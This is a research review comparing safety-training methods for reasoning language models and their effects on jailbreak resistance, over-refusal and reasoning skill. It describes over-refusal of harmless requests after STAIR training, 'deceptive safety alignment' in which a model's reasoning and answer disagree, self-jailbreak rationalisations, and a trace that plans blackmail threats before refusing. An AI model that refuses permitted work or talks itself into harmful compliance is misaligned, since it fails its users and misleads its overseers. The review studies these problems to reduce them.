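Unlike the search, this process reward model can score a partial response without finishing it, so it is useful when the trained model answers users. In best-of-N, the trained model writes N full responses and the reward model picks one. In beam search, the reward model scores partial responses after each step, and the weaker ones are dropped. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, beam search raised the trained Llama model's score from 0.880 to 0.939, close to Claude 3.5's 0.936.

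Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing among four responses: using the model's direct ratings, or using the reward model trained on such ratings. After one round of training, the two methods were almost equally safe, scoring 0.737 with self-ratings and 0.738 with the reward model on StrongReject. On AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, the reward model did better, at 33.1% against 32.0%. They attribute this to noise in single self-ratings, since the reward model learned from averages of many. Choosing among eight candidates raised the time per StrongReject prompt from 0.31 to 1.07 seconds.

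### Results for Llama and Qwen

The experiments began with two ordinary chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2-7B. For StrongReject, GPT-4o graded responses to disguised harmful requests, with 1 as the safest score. The figures average the scores for two kinds of jailbreak. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites the request, and in the other, the prompt misrepresents its purpose. In the table, "Ordinary DPO" means preference training on whole responses from existing datasets. SACPO is a two-step form of DPO that aims to limit the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Self-Rewarding trains a model on whole responses that it has written and rated itself.

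| Training | Llama: StrongReject | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Qwen: StrongReject | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.405 | 85.6% | 25.6% | 0.381 | 87.5% | 20.1% |
| Supervised | 0.470 | 72.0% | 9.2% | 0.495 | 82.3% | 8.9% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.505 | 84.2% | 15.3% | 0.503 | 81.4% | 11.5% |
| SACPO | 0.726 | 86.5% | 20.4% | 0.558 | 85.2% | 17.0% |
| Self-Rewarding | 0.463 | 88.1% | 26.4% | 0.506 | 87.3% | 14.7% |
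| STAIR, warm-up only | 0.654 | 86.1% | 31.2% | 0.736 | 84.6% | 20.3% |
| STAIR, one round | 0.696 | 86.8% | 34.5% | 0.761 | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| STAIR, two rounds | 0.797 | 87.3% | 36.2% | 0.814 | 86.1% | 24.9% |
| STAIR, three rounds | 0.880 | 87.6% | 38.7% | 0.849 | 85.8% | 26.3% |

Both models became much harder to jailbreak. Llama's GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.0 points and Qwen's fell by 1.7, so the safety tax is zero for Llama and 1.7 points for Qwen. Neither change is clear evidence of an effect on mathematics, because GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems and chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.5 points either way between two scores at this level. The test can still detect large losses, such as the 13.6 points Llama lost in the supervised run.

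Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 84.6% during the warm-up on GPT-4o's text, then rose by about a point over the three rounds on the model's own steps. This fits the evidence from Lee and colleagues that self-written safety data tend to preserve reasoning better, but the difference is so small that it is only a hint.

The warm-up also accounts for about half of Llama's total safety gain on StrongReject and three quarters of Qwen's. This stage is supervised training on another model's reasoning, and it happens before any intrinsic reward or step value is used.

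The Self-Rewarding row is a useful comparison because that method's reward also comes from the model itself. The training preserved Llama's math performance but barely improved its resistance to jailbreaks. The trained model refused 99% of the openly harmful requests in XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring refusals, so the training seems to have strengthened its existing tendency to refuse such requests automatically. Self-Rewarding differs from STAIR in its response format, its reward and its use of whole responses, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference in results.

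### Step training against whole-response training

In a better-controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the unit of training and kept the search trees and the number of training examples the same. They started each version from the warmed-up Llama model.

| Training after the warm-up | StrongReject | Harmful XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
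| Supervised, whole responses | 0.622 | 87.0% | 85.3% | 28.1% |
| DPO, whole responses | 0.666 | 92.5% | 86.5% | 32.9% |
| DPO, pairs of steps | 0.696 | 94.0% | 86.8% | 34.5% |

Training on pairs of steps did best on every measure, but it beat DPO on whole responses by only 0.03 on StrongReject and 0.3 points on GSM8K, or about four problems. Each version was trained only once, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. It does not support the idea that step-level training preserved the model's mathematical ability, because whole-response DPO on the same trees preserved it almost as well.

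Generating new data in each round made a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues got a StrongReject score of 0.880 when they spread the prompts over three rounds, 0.734 when they generated data for all the prompts in a single round, and 0.675 when they trained three times as long on the first round's data. The model improves between rounds, so its later trees contain better steps to learn from.

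### Refusals of harmless requests

Half of the prompts in each round are ordinary requests. Every answer to these should earn a safety rating of 1, so the safety constraint has no effect and the search selects only for helpfulness. This balance probably explains much of the rise on AlpacaEval, and it means STAIR's results reflect both the constraint and a large amount of helpfulness training. Zhang and colleagues varied the proportion of safety data during the warm-up and found the usual trade-off. More safety data made the model safer but less helpful, although both scores stayed above those of the original model.

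The training data as described contain nothing in between, such as harmless requests that look alarming. The main experiments do not test this case either, because they use only the harmful half of XSTest. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the trained models on the harmless half. The original Llama model answered 93.6% of those prompts, and the STAIR version answered 64.0%. The STAIR version of Qwen-2 answered 58.4%, but there is no score from before training, so the size of its drop is unknown.

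The rating scheme probably explains this. If the model mistakes a question about killing a frozen computer process for a harmful one, its instructions require it to mark any answer except a refusal as unsafe. A perfect answer then scores −3 instead of 3, while a refusal scores 1. The search will find steps that lead to refusals, and training will make those steps more common. No outside check corrects the mistake, because the same model rates the answers.

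STAIR's own results may show the same problem. InfoFlow measures whether a model handles private information as people would. Zhang and colleagues attribute a competing method's low InfoFlow scores to over-refusal. STAIR's scores fell in the last round of training, from 0.770 to 0.740 for Llama and from 0.865 to 0.764 for Qwen, while resistance to jailbreaks kept rising.

Cao and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, found that STAIR raised the average share of safe responses from 50% for the original Llama model to 82% across eight conditions, one without a jailbreak. Protection was weakest against PAIR when the attacker tailored its prompts to the trained model, with 42% of responses safe, up from 26%. When the attacker had written its prompts against GPT-4o-mini instead, 68% were safe.

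Their own reinforcement-learning method answered 99.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts while resisting jailbreaks better than STAIR did. Its training data included many harmless prompts written to look like attacks, and its reward had a separate term for not refusing them. Safety training therefore does not have to cause heavy over-refusal. However, their model lost 4.4 points on MATH500, compared with 1.0 for STAIR.

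### Harder tests and reasoning models

GSM8K is too easy to settle whether STAIR preserves reasoning. Both models already solved more than 85% of its grade-school problems, most of which need only a few steps. Later work uses a wider range of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, for example, add MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA, and average the results of eight attempts at each problem.

Cao and colleagues' tests partly fill this gap for Llama. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

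| Test | Original Llama | After STAIR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| HumanEval | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| MMLU | 69.1% | 71.1% |

The changes in mathematics and coding amount to about five and four problems, respectively, so the results show no large loss, though a small one remains possible.

STAIR also changes how the models answer, and some of the benefit in the main results could come from writing out the steps. When a prompt asks the original models to reason step by step, their GSM8K scores rise to 87.1% for Llama and 88.1% for Qwen. Compared with these scores, Llama's gain from STAIR shrinks to half a point and Qwen's loss grows to 2.4 points. A better control would be a model with the same warm-up, search and step training but a reward for helpfulness alone. Without it, the results can't show whether the safety constraint held back part of the improvement.

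The largest open question is how STAIR would affect a model that has already learned to reason at length, since Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They did fine-tune one such model, R1-Distill-8B, to reason about written safety policies, following OpenAI's deliberative alignment method. Its GSM8K score fell only from 91.3% to 91.1%, still above the STAIR model's 87.6%. Its safety improved less than the STAIR model's, and after training it scored 0.576 on the PAIR attack, compared with 0.792 for the STAIR model.

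Applying STAIR to such a model would raise two difficulties. The warm-up would replace the model's own way of reasoning with short titled blocks from GPT-4o, and training on unfamiliar text seems to have damaged reasoning in several of the supervised experiments. The search would also take much longer. STAIR's training took 30 hours on eight GPUs, most of it spent building trees from responses that averaged a little over 500 tokens after the warm-up. The reasoning model that Jin and colleagues trained on code began with responses of about 7,300 tokens. If training time grows in proportion to response length, the same procedure would take more than two weeks.

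## SARA and related methods: rewarding safe reasoning directly

SARA (safety-aware reasoning alignment) is one of the methods that judge the reasoning trace itself, whereas STAIR rates only the final answer. Xiangyu Zhou and colleagues at Wayne State University presented SARA in September 2026 in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*.

### How often reasoning and answers disagree

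Zhou and colleagues first measured how often a trace and its answer point in opposite directions on safety. They gave harmful prompts to five reasoning models and checked each response in three steps:

1. A judge model looks through the trace for a safety-aware sentence, meaning one that recognizes the request as harmful and uses this to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that notes the harm but leaves room to carry on does not count.
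2. A safety classifier labels the whole trace safe or unsafe and then does the same for the answer.
3. The trace counts as safe if it contains a safety-aware sentence or if the classifier passes it. A safe trace with an unsafe answer is a disagreement, and so is an unsafe trace with a safe answer.

The table gives the share of responses with a disagreement. R1-Qwen3-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained by DeepSeek. With prefilling, an attacker supplies the beginning of the trace.

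| Model | StrongReject | With prefilling | SafeChain | With prefilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8% | 37.4% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 23.6% | 28.8% | 22.4% | 26.2% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 33.2% | 15.0% | 34.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Prefilling raised the rate in nine of the ten comparisons. Even without prefilling, three of the models disagreed on at least 20% of the SafeChain prompts. Most of these rates are far higher than those Li and colleagues found, partly because they counted only seriously harmful text, while this measure uses yes-or-no labels.

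The measure is also lenient in that it counts any trace with a safety-aware sentence as safe, even one that plans a poisoning in detail before deciding to refuse.

The automated labels matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 92 of 100 responses from R1-Distill-14B. The automated method found 18 disagreements and the labellers found at least 20, so its errors roughly cancel out in the total. However, an 8% error rate makes small figures, such as GPT-OSS-20B's 5.8%, hard to interpret.

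Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive safety alignment" and describe unsafe reasoning before a safe answer as the more common kind. Their figures do not always support this. On StrongReject, 65.8% of R1-Distill-14B's traces had a safety-aware sentence but only 61.0% of its answers were safe, so at least 15.5 of the 26.2 percentage points of disagreement must be safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. In the hand-checked sample from the same model and test, however, the automated labels showed 13 cases of unsafe reasoning before a safe answer and 5 of the reverse. In either case, counting mismatches does not show whether the model intended to deceive.

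To explain the gap, they compared the models' activations on harmless and harmful prompts. The average activations for the two groups were much further apart just before the answer than just before the trace (59.1 versus 8.5 in R1-Distill-14B). They suggest that rewarding only answers leads a model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones mainly at that point. However, GPT-OSS-20B shows the same pattern (64.1 versus 15.2) and has the lowest disagreement rates of the five models, so the pattern alone can't explain the disagreement. The measurement before the answer also used an empty trace, so it doesn't show how real reasoning changes the activations.

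### A reward for recognizing harm early

For a harmful prompt, SARA's reward is

reward = ½ × T × E + ½ × A

where T is a safety model's probability that the trace is safe and A is its probability that the answer is safe. E measures how early the model recognizes the harm:

E = 1 − k / N

N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the number that come before the first safety-aware sentence. If there is no such sentence, E is 0. Because T is multiplied by E, the reasoning half of the reward is high only when the trace is safe overall and its first safety-aware sentence comes early.

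SARA samples four responses to each prompt and computes advantages as GRPO does. Suppose all four have traces of ten sentences:

| First safety-aware sentence | T | E | A | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 | +1.69 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| None | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.56 |
| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.88 |

The judge examines single sentences, but the program combines everything into one number and gives every token in the response the same advantage. The sentence that recognizes the harm therefore gets no more credit than the sentences around it. In the second row, training discourages even the refusal at the end, because the response recognized the harm late.

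The kind of response in the third row could be a good one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to tell people of other races, ages and genders not to talk to him. The model never calls the request harmful, but it steers the user towards getting along with people. Their measure counts this trace as safe, yet the reward gives no credit for its reasoning.

Unlike STAIR's formula, SARA's does not guarantee that a safe answer scores higher than an unsafe one. A perfect trace followed by a harmful answer can score 0.5, the same as a safe answer whose trace has no safety-aware sentence. The constraint is one term in a sum, with a weight the developer sets in advance.

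Under the position formula, a model could also raise E by writing more after it has recognized the harm. If the third sentence is the first safety-aware one, E is 0.6 in a five-sentence trace and 0.9 in a twenty-sentence trace. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the traces grew longer.

For harmless prompts, the reward depends only on whether the model answers. Another judge scores the answer for refusal from 0 to 10, and

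reward = 1 − refusal score / 10

so a complete refusal earns 0 and a full answer earns 1. This reward does not measure correctness, and the training data contain no set of mathematics or coding problems. Any effect on reasoning would therefore be a side effect.

### Effects on safety, over-refusal and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, making one pass over 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones that tend to provoke refusals. Half the examples included a misleading start to the reasoning trace, to teach the model to recover from one.

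The main comparison is with RECAP, an earlier method that uses the same kind of training but rewards only the final answer. Both methods used the same 2,000 prompts.

| Measure | R1-Qwen3-8B: before | RECAP | SARA | R1-Distill-14B: before | RECAP | SARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-aware traces, SafeChain | 56.6% | 71.0% | 72.8% | 33.8% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Safe answers, SafeChain | 79.8% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 64.0% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
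| Disagreement, SafeChain | 15.0% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Disagreement, StrongReject with prefilling | 33.2% | 29.1% | 14.7% | 25.6% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | 67.6% | 67.0% | 91.2% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 66.5% | 76.0% | 88.0% | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| GSM8K | 85.4% | 86.1% | 86.3% | 81.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.0% | 62.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 55.7% | 56.6% |

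On ordinary harmful prompts, rewarding the answer alone reduced disagreement about as much as SARA did, and slightly more of the answers were safe. Rewarding the reasoning made a clear difference only under prefilling, where SARA halved RECAP's disagreement rate on the 8B model.

The judge that identifies safety-aware sentences in these tests also supplied part of SARA's reward, so the model could have learned to score well with that judge in particular. But two other judges gave similar results. Under prefilling, SARA's lead over RECAP in safety-aware traces on the 8B model was 17 points with the original judge and 15 and 18 with the others.

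The misleading starts explain part of the weak result on ordinary prompts. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, 89.0% of the 8B model's traces on SafeChain were safety-aware, compared with 75.2% for RECAP, also without them. Disagreement was still similar for the two methods, at 2.0% and 1.2%.

SARA sharply reduced over-refusal on the 8B model. The 14B model already answered nearly every harmless prompt, so it had little room to improve. The separate reward for harmless prompts is the most likely reason for the 8B model's gain, but there is no run without that reward to confirm this.

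The effect on reasoning looks negligible. GSM8K and MMLU-Pro scores changed by less than a point in either direction, which gives a safety tax of zero for the 8B model and 0.3 points on GSM8K for the 14B model. However, these benchmarks are not demanding tests of long reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues did not test competition mathematics or coding. The training also combined light LoRA updates with responses the model wrote itself, which did the least damage in the earlier supervised experiments, so the reward design may have contributed little to the result.

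They also trained the 8B model with each part of the reward separately. These are the results on ordinary SafeChain prompts:

| What the reward measures | Safety-aware traces | Safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Safety of the whole trace only (T) | 65.4% | 97.4% |
| Early recognition only (E) | 71.4% | 87.4% |
| Full SARA reward | 72.8% | 95.4% |

Rewarding a safe trace made the answers almost as safe as rewarding the answers did. Rewarding early recognition alone produced as many safety-aware traces as the answer-only reward, but 12.6% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for the answer-only reward. Rewarding how reasoning looks may change a model's reasoning text without changing its behavior.

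### SaRO: preferring earlier reflection

A team at Peking University had used the idea of early recognition more than a year before, in preference training instead of a reward. Mou, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SaRO*, worked with base models that did not yet reason at length. They first fine-tuned the models on about 10,500 responses with reasoning by GPT-4o, roughly a quarter of them about safety. They then built preference data from 580 harmful requests:

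1. For each request, they took a safe and an unsafe response from an existing dataset. GPT-4o wrote a trace leading to the safe one, and a model without safety training wrote a trace leading to the unsafe one.
2. GPT-4o split the unsafe trace into steps.
3. At each step, GPT-4o wrote a reflection that questions the direction of the reasoning and turns it towards a safe answer.
4. The program ranked the resulting traces, preferring those in which the reflection comes earlier.

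For example, a trace that reconsiders after its first step ranks above one that reconsiders after its third, even if both end in a safe answer. Ranking traces this way produced 11,598 training examples, about 20 per request. The models trained with DPO on whole responses. If two traces begin with identical steps, those steps cancel out, so DPO compares the traces only from the point where one reflects and the other continues.

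In the table, "Ordinary safety training" is fine-tuning and DPO on responses without reasoning. The attack success rate is for WildJailbreak.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: attack success | Harmless XSTest refused | MATH | HumanEval | Qwen2-7B: attack success | Harmless XSTest refused | MATH | HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 25.2% | 11.6% | 31.7% | 24.1% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
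| Ordinary safety training | 36.2% | 8.9% | 12.8% | 41.5% | 31.8% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Reasoning warm-up | 23.4% | 7.8% | 15.6% | 43.8% | 27.2% | 3.7% | 48.6% | 67.8% |
| Warm-up, then safe over unsafe traces | 17.4% | 6.7% | 15.0% | 44.7% | 20.8% | 4.4% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
| Full SaRO, with earlier reflection | 13.8% | 7.4% | 15.4% | 42.8% | 13.3% | 5.2% | 51.8% | 67.8% |

The last stage lowered the attack success rate by 3.6 points for Llama and 7.5 for Qwen, with little change in mathematics, coding or over-refusal. It also added more than five times as many safety examples as the stage before it. Mou and colleagues did not train on the same examples with the order of reflection shuffled, so part of the gain could come from the extra data.

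SaRO's models did not lose reasoning ability, but they had little before training. Llama-3-8B initially solved 11.6% of the MATH problems, and its small gain probably came from the warm-up, which taught it to reason step by step. The results provide little evidence about whether a model that already solves competition problems would keep that ability.

Training on reflection changed the traces. Llama reflected on or corrected its reasoning in 122 of 200 responses to WildJailbreak prompts after the warm-up, and in 194 after the full training. To test whether such text influences the answer, Mou and colleagues gave the untrained base model traces from the warmed-up Llama model to complete. Its responses were harmful for 2.5% of the prompts from one collection and 16.5% from another, compared with 100% for both without a trace. The base model's rate on the same collections was only about 60%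 in their main results, so the 100% baseline may exaggerate the effect. Even so, the experiment suggests that safety reasoning in the context can steer a model that has had no safety training.

The reasoning also makes responses longer. SaRO's Llama model averaged 422 tokens on ordinary conversation questions, compared with 135 after ordinary safety training. Choosing the shortest of five GPT-4o traces for the warm-up cut the average to 232 tokens but raised the attack success rate from 13.8% to 18.7%.

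*ARMOR* (2025) divides the reasoning more rigidly, into three fixed parts. The model first identifies the strategy that a prompt uses to get around safety training, then identifies the user's real intent, and finally judges whether helping would be safe. *ARMOR* compares each part with known labels and trains the model on preferred and rejected steps. The fixed parts make the steps easier to score, but the scheme can't supply rewards for reasoning in general, because a mathematics problem, for example, has no hidden strategy or intent to identify.

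### Correcting the steps that override a warning

Early recognition helps only if the model acts on it. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found that reasoning models often recognise that a request is harmful and then justify helping with it. This pattern, which they call self-jailbreak, accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed and 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In more than half of these cases, the model decided that a warning would be enough and answered. In most of the rest, it invented an innocent purpose for the request, for example that the user might be a student.

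SARA's definition of a safety-aware sentence partly allows for this, since the sentence has to use the recognition to refuse, stop or redirect. But a later sentence can still reverse that decision.

Mao and colleagues correct the reversal with a method called Chain-of-Guardrail. They divide a trace into three parts, in which the model notices the risk, analyses it and decides how to respond. A classifier identifies how the model talked itself into complying. The model then repairs its own reasoning in one of two ways:

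- **Rewriting.** The model keeps the part that notices the risk and writes new versions of the analysis and the decision.
- **Self-check.** The model leaves the faulty trace as it is and adds a passage at the end that finds the mistake and leads to a safe answer.

Both versions use supervised fine-tuning, so there is no reward. The self-check version trains only on the added passage and the answer, with the faulty reasoning as context. The training prompts were 15,000 harmful requests.

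| Training | Qwen3-8B: attack success | Reasoning | Qwen3-14B: attack success | Reasoning | Qwen3-32B: attack success | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.7% | 81.3% | 36.3% | 83.6% | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 16.2% | 79.6% | 17.4% | 79.6% | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewriting | 11.5% | 79.9% | 8.0% | 83.2% | 6.1% | 84.9% |
| Self-check | 11.5% | 80.8% | 8.7% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 83.6% |

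The attack success rate averages five tests, and the reasoning score averages GPQA, AIME 2024, MATH500 and HumanEval. The safety tax is between 0.3 and 2.2 points in all six cases. This is better evidence about reasoning than SARA's or SaRO's, because the models were strong reasoners and the tests were harder.

The training prompts were all harmful, and Mao and colleagues report no test for over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless prompts that look alarming. The DirectRefusal experiments showed that a model can keep its reasoning scores and still refuse many such prompts.

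The 8B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.0% when it trained only on the self-check and 22.4% when it also trained on the faulty reasoning. On PAIR attacks, the rate rose from 26.8% to 59.8%. Training a model to recover from unsafe reasoning seems to be useful, but training it to imitate that reasoning seems to be harmful.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to training on the model's own responses. A guard model monitors the trace, cuts it where it turns unsafe and stores the fragment, and training teaches the model to recover from that point. Some evidence also suggests that correction works best near the start. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), inserting a short corrective phrase during the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to keep the rest of the response safe. That method acts while the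 model is answering, so it does not show that training for early recognition has the same effect.

Corrected text can supply a safe example when all of the model's own responses are unsafe, which a reward alone can't do. In a group of only unsafe responses, GRPO has no safe response to reinforce, and Chen and colleagues show that such groups can do further damage. Many training programs add a small bonus for variety. If every response within the model's reach is unsafe, this bonus spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe response. With equal weights on the bonus and the drift penalty, the probabilities of two unsafe responses would move from 80% and 20% to 67% and 33%.

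Three general fixes for groups with identical rewards did not improve on ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues' method, which includes training on written safe responses, had an average error rate of 1.9% on Qwen3-8B across harmful and harmless prompts. Without that training, the rate was 4.7%.

SARA's graded scores avoid part of this problem. Four responses with equally unsafe answers can still have traces that score differently, so their advantages need not be zero. But training then favours the highest-scoring trace in a group where every answer is harmful, whereas a corrected trace shows the model a safe response.

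### The case for exploring unsafe reasoning

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, deliberately reward harmful reasoning. They argue that a model needs to be able to think through the harmful reading of an ambiguous prompt to tell whether that reading is right. A model trained to avoid such thoughts may refuse whenever one interpretation is unsafe. They point out that a model can follow a wrong idea when solving math problems, notice the mistake and recover, and they want the same ability for safety. Sun and colleagues take the opposite position in SAVeR², where the judge's instructions rule out harmful detail even in the reasoning trace.

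Kim and Kumar tested four open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful prompts. Most traces stayed safe throughout. When a trace became harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too, so the models were poor at recovering.

The SEAR method uses two rewards on harmful prompts, both based on a moderation model that scores how harmful a text is from 0 to 1. The reasoning reward is the trace's harmfulness score, capped at 0.3 to avoid encouraging extreme content. The answer reward is 1 minus the answer's harmfulness score. On harmless prompts, SEAR rewards the model for being helpful and not refusing.

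Adding the two rewards together failed. Answers soon became as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to ordinary prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. Kim and Kumar then left out responses whose answers already had the highest safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe answers usually follow safe reasoning and training on one strengthened the other.

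The version that worked computes separate advantages for the trace and the answer. A group of four responses illustrates the difference:

| Trace | Answer | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Advantage of every token, rewards added | Advantage of trace tokens, separate | Advantage of answer tokens, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Safe | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.29 | +1 | +1 |
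| Harmful | Unsafe | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.59 | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Safe | 0 | 1.0 | +0.59 | −1 | +1 |
| Harmless | Unsafe | 0 | 0.2 | −1.29 | −1 | −1 |

When the rewards are summed, training discourages the harmful trace in the second row and encourages the harmless one in the third, because the answer rewards outweigh the trace rewards. With separate advantages, training adjusts each part of the response according to its own reward. This gives finer feedback than SARA's single score, but it divides the response into only two parts and does not score individual steps.

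Kim and Kumar trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and scored it by combining the share of attacks it resisted with the share of harmless but alarming prompts it answered. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for adding the rewards and 0.892 for rewarding only the answer. Each score comes from a model that averages the weights of four training runs, and Kim and Kumar give no estimate of how much the scores would vary if they repeated the whole procedure.

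The combined score is a quadratic mean, so a high value on one component can offset a low value on the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, but it would score 0 under the harmonic mean that Zhou and colleagues use for their own summary. The three methods also differ by only 0.02 to 0.04.

SEAR had the best average of the three on five general tests, including GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA. This comparison includes only trained models, so it does not measure the safety tax.

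### Whether to penalize unsafe thoughts

No experiment compares the two positions directly. Kim and Kumar did not train a version with a reward for safe reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues did not train one with a reward for harmful exploration. SEAR is also much smaller than the two models trained with SARA.

A model can probably avoid over-refusal without exploring harmful reasoning. SARA rewards safe reasoning, and the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that its 8B model answered rose from 67.6% to 91.2%. Chen and colleagues' method also scores the reasoning trace for safety, and its four main models refused at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Both methods have a separate reward for harmless prompts, which may affect over-refusal more than how the model reasons about harmful ones.

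Kim and Kumar have evidence that exploration can help. With the same data and starting model, SEAR did better than rewarding the answer alone. It also gave slightly safer answers when someone else had written a harmful start to the trace, scoring 0.90 against 0.87 for safety on one set of prompts and 0.82 against 0.77 on another. However, the experiments do not show that the model uses its harmful reasoning to resolve ambiguity. Some of the gain could have come from giving the trace and the answer separate credit. A version that rewarded safe traces in the same way would have tested this.

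How much harm exploratory reasoning can do depends on who can read the trace. In one published example, SEAR's model responds to a guide to blackmail by working out what to demand and how to make the threat believable. It notes that this is illegal, returns to planning the threats and finally refuses. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer, which is reasonable if the trace stays hidden, but anyone can read the plan if the model is open.

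Mao and colleagues' result with masked training suggests a compromise in which the model sees unsafe reasoning and learns to correct it but is never rewarded for writing it. This method would still need a judge that can distinguish considering a harm from planning one, and it would be vulnerable to the labelling problems that Kakkar and colleagues found.

For a model whose traces people will see, the evidence favours SARA's side of the dispute, because its models became safer and their refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by at most one point on any of the three over-refusal tests. SEAR's more useful contribution may be computing separate advantages for the trace and the answer. SARA could do the same, applying its reasoning reward only to the trace and its answer reward only to the answer, so that a correct refusal would no longer lose credit because the model recognised the harm late.

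## SAVeR²: four safety rewards with protection for the reasoning gradient

Sun and colleagues published SAVeR² in November 2026. Unlike SARA, it trains on safety and reasoning problems together. When the safety update would make the model worse at the reasoning problems, SAVeR² removes the part of the update that would do so. Sun and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the safety tax.

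The paper also describes SAVeR² as drawing on the model's "intrinsic" reasoning, meaning an ability the model already has. The safety rewards come from an outside judge, GPT-4o, so they are not intrinsic.

### The warm-up and the choice of prompts

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning on 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1, with responses written by a stronger reasoning model. In each reasoning trace, that model assesses the request, identifies the malicious intent and justifies a refusal. In the answer, it refuses and offers a safe alternative. In a test on the 1.5B model, the average reward after 20 updates of reinforcement learning was 0.75 with this fine-tuning and 0.42 without it. After 100 updates, the gap was smaller, with averages of 0.89 and 0.72.

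The published settings for this stage are puzzling because one pass over 100 examples in batches of 128 is a single update, and the learning rate was low. Yet the 1.5B model's share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 33% to 89%, while the 7B model's rose only from 52% to 57%.

The next stage picks prompts of moderate difficulty. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with identical rewards, which is what very easy and very hard prompts tend to produce. The warmed-up model therefore answers each candidate prompt several times, and the program defines the prompt's difficulty d as 1 minus the average reward. It discards the easiest tenth and samples from the rest with weight

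w = exp( −(d − d\*)² / 2s² )

where d\* is the mean difficulty of the remaining prompts and s is their standard deviation. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, a prompt of difficulty 0.9 is about a seventh as likely to enter the training set as one of difficulty 0.5. The total reward in a comparison run with randomly chosen prompts never settled.

This left 1,000 training prompts for the 1.5B model, 2,000 for the 7B, 3,000 for the 14B and 15,000 for DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters.

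### Four scores from a judge

For a harmful prompt, the judge gives four scores between 0 and 1.

| Reward | What the judge reads | What earns points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety reasoning | Trace | Half a point for naming every key risk, half for containing nothing harmful |
| Absence of harm | Answer | Half a point for avoiding the harm, and another half for also being useful within safe limits |
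| Consistency | Trace and answer | 0.4 for an answer that follows from the trace, 0.3 for adding no new information, 0.3 for taking the same position on safety |
| Usefulness | Answer | Giving safe, constructive advice |

Sun and colleagues say the absence-of-harm reward also covers the trace, but the judge's published instructions include only the answer. The only direct penalty for harmful content in the trace is therefore half a point in the first row.

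Before training, another model writes notes on each prompt, such as the risks a good trace should mention and the advice a good answer could include. With these notes, GPT-4o's average error against human scores fell from 0.16 to 0.10. People and GPT-4o agreed on 90% to 94% of held-out judgments, depending on the reward.

Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge than GPT-4o, worked nearly as well. The 7B model trained with it gave safe responses to 97.5% of prompts on StrongReject and WildJailbreak, compared with 98.7% with GPT-4o as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B itself answered only 72.5% of such prompts safely. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained model learns more than its judge's own behaviour. However, judging with notes to refer to is probably easier than responding well, and both results are so close to 100% that these tests could hardly show a difference between judges.

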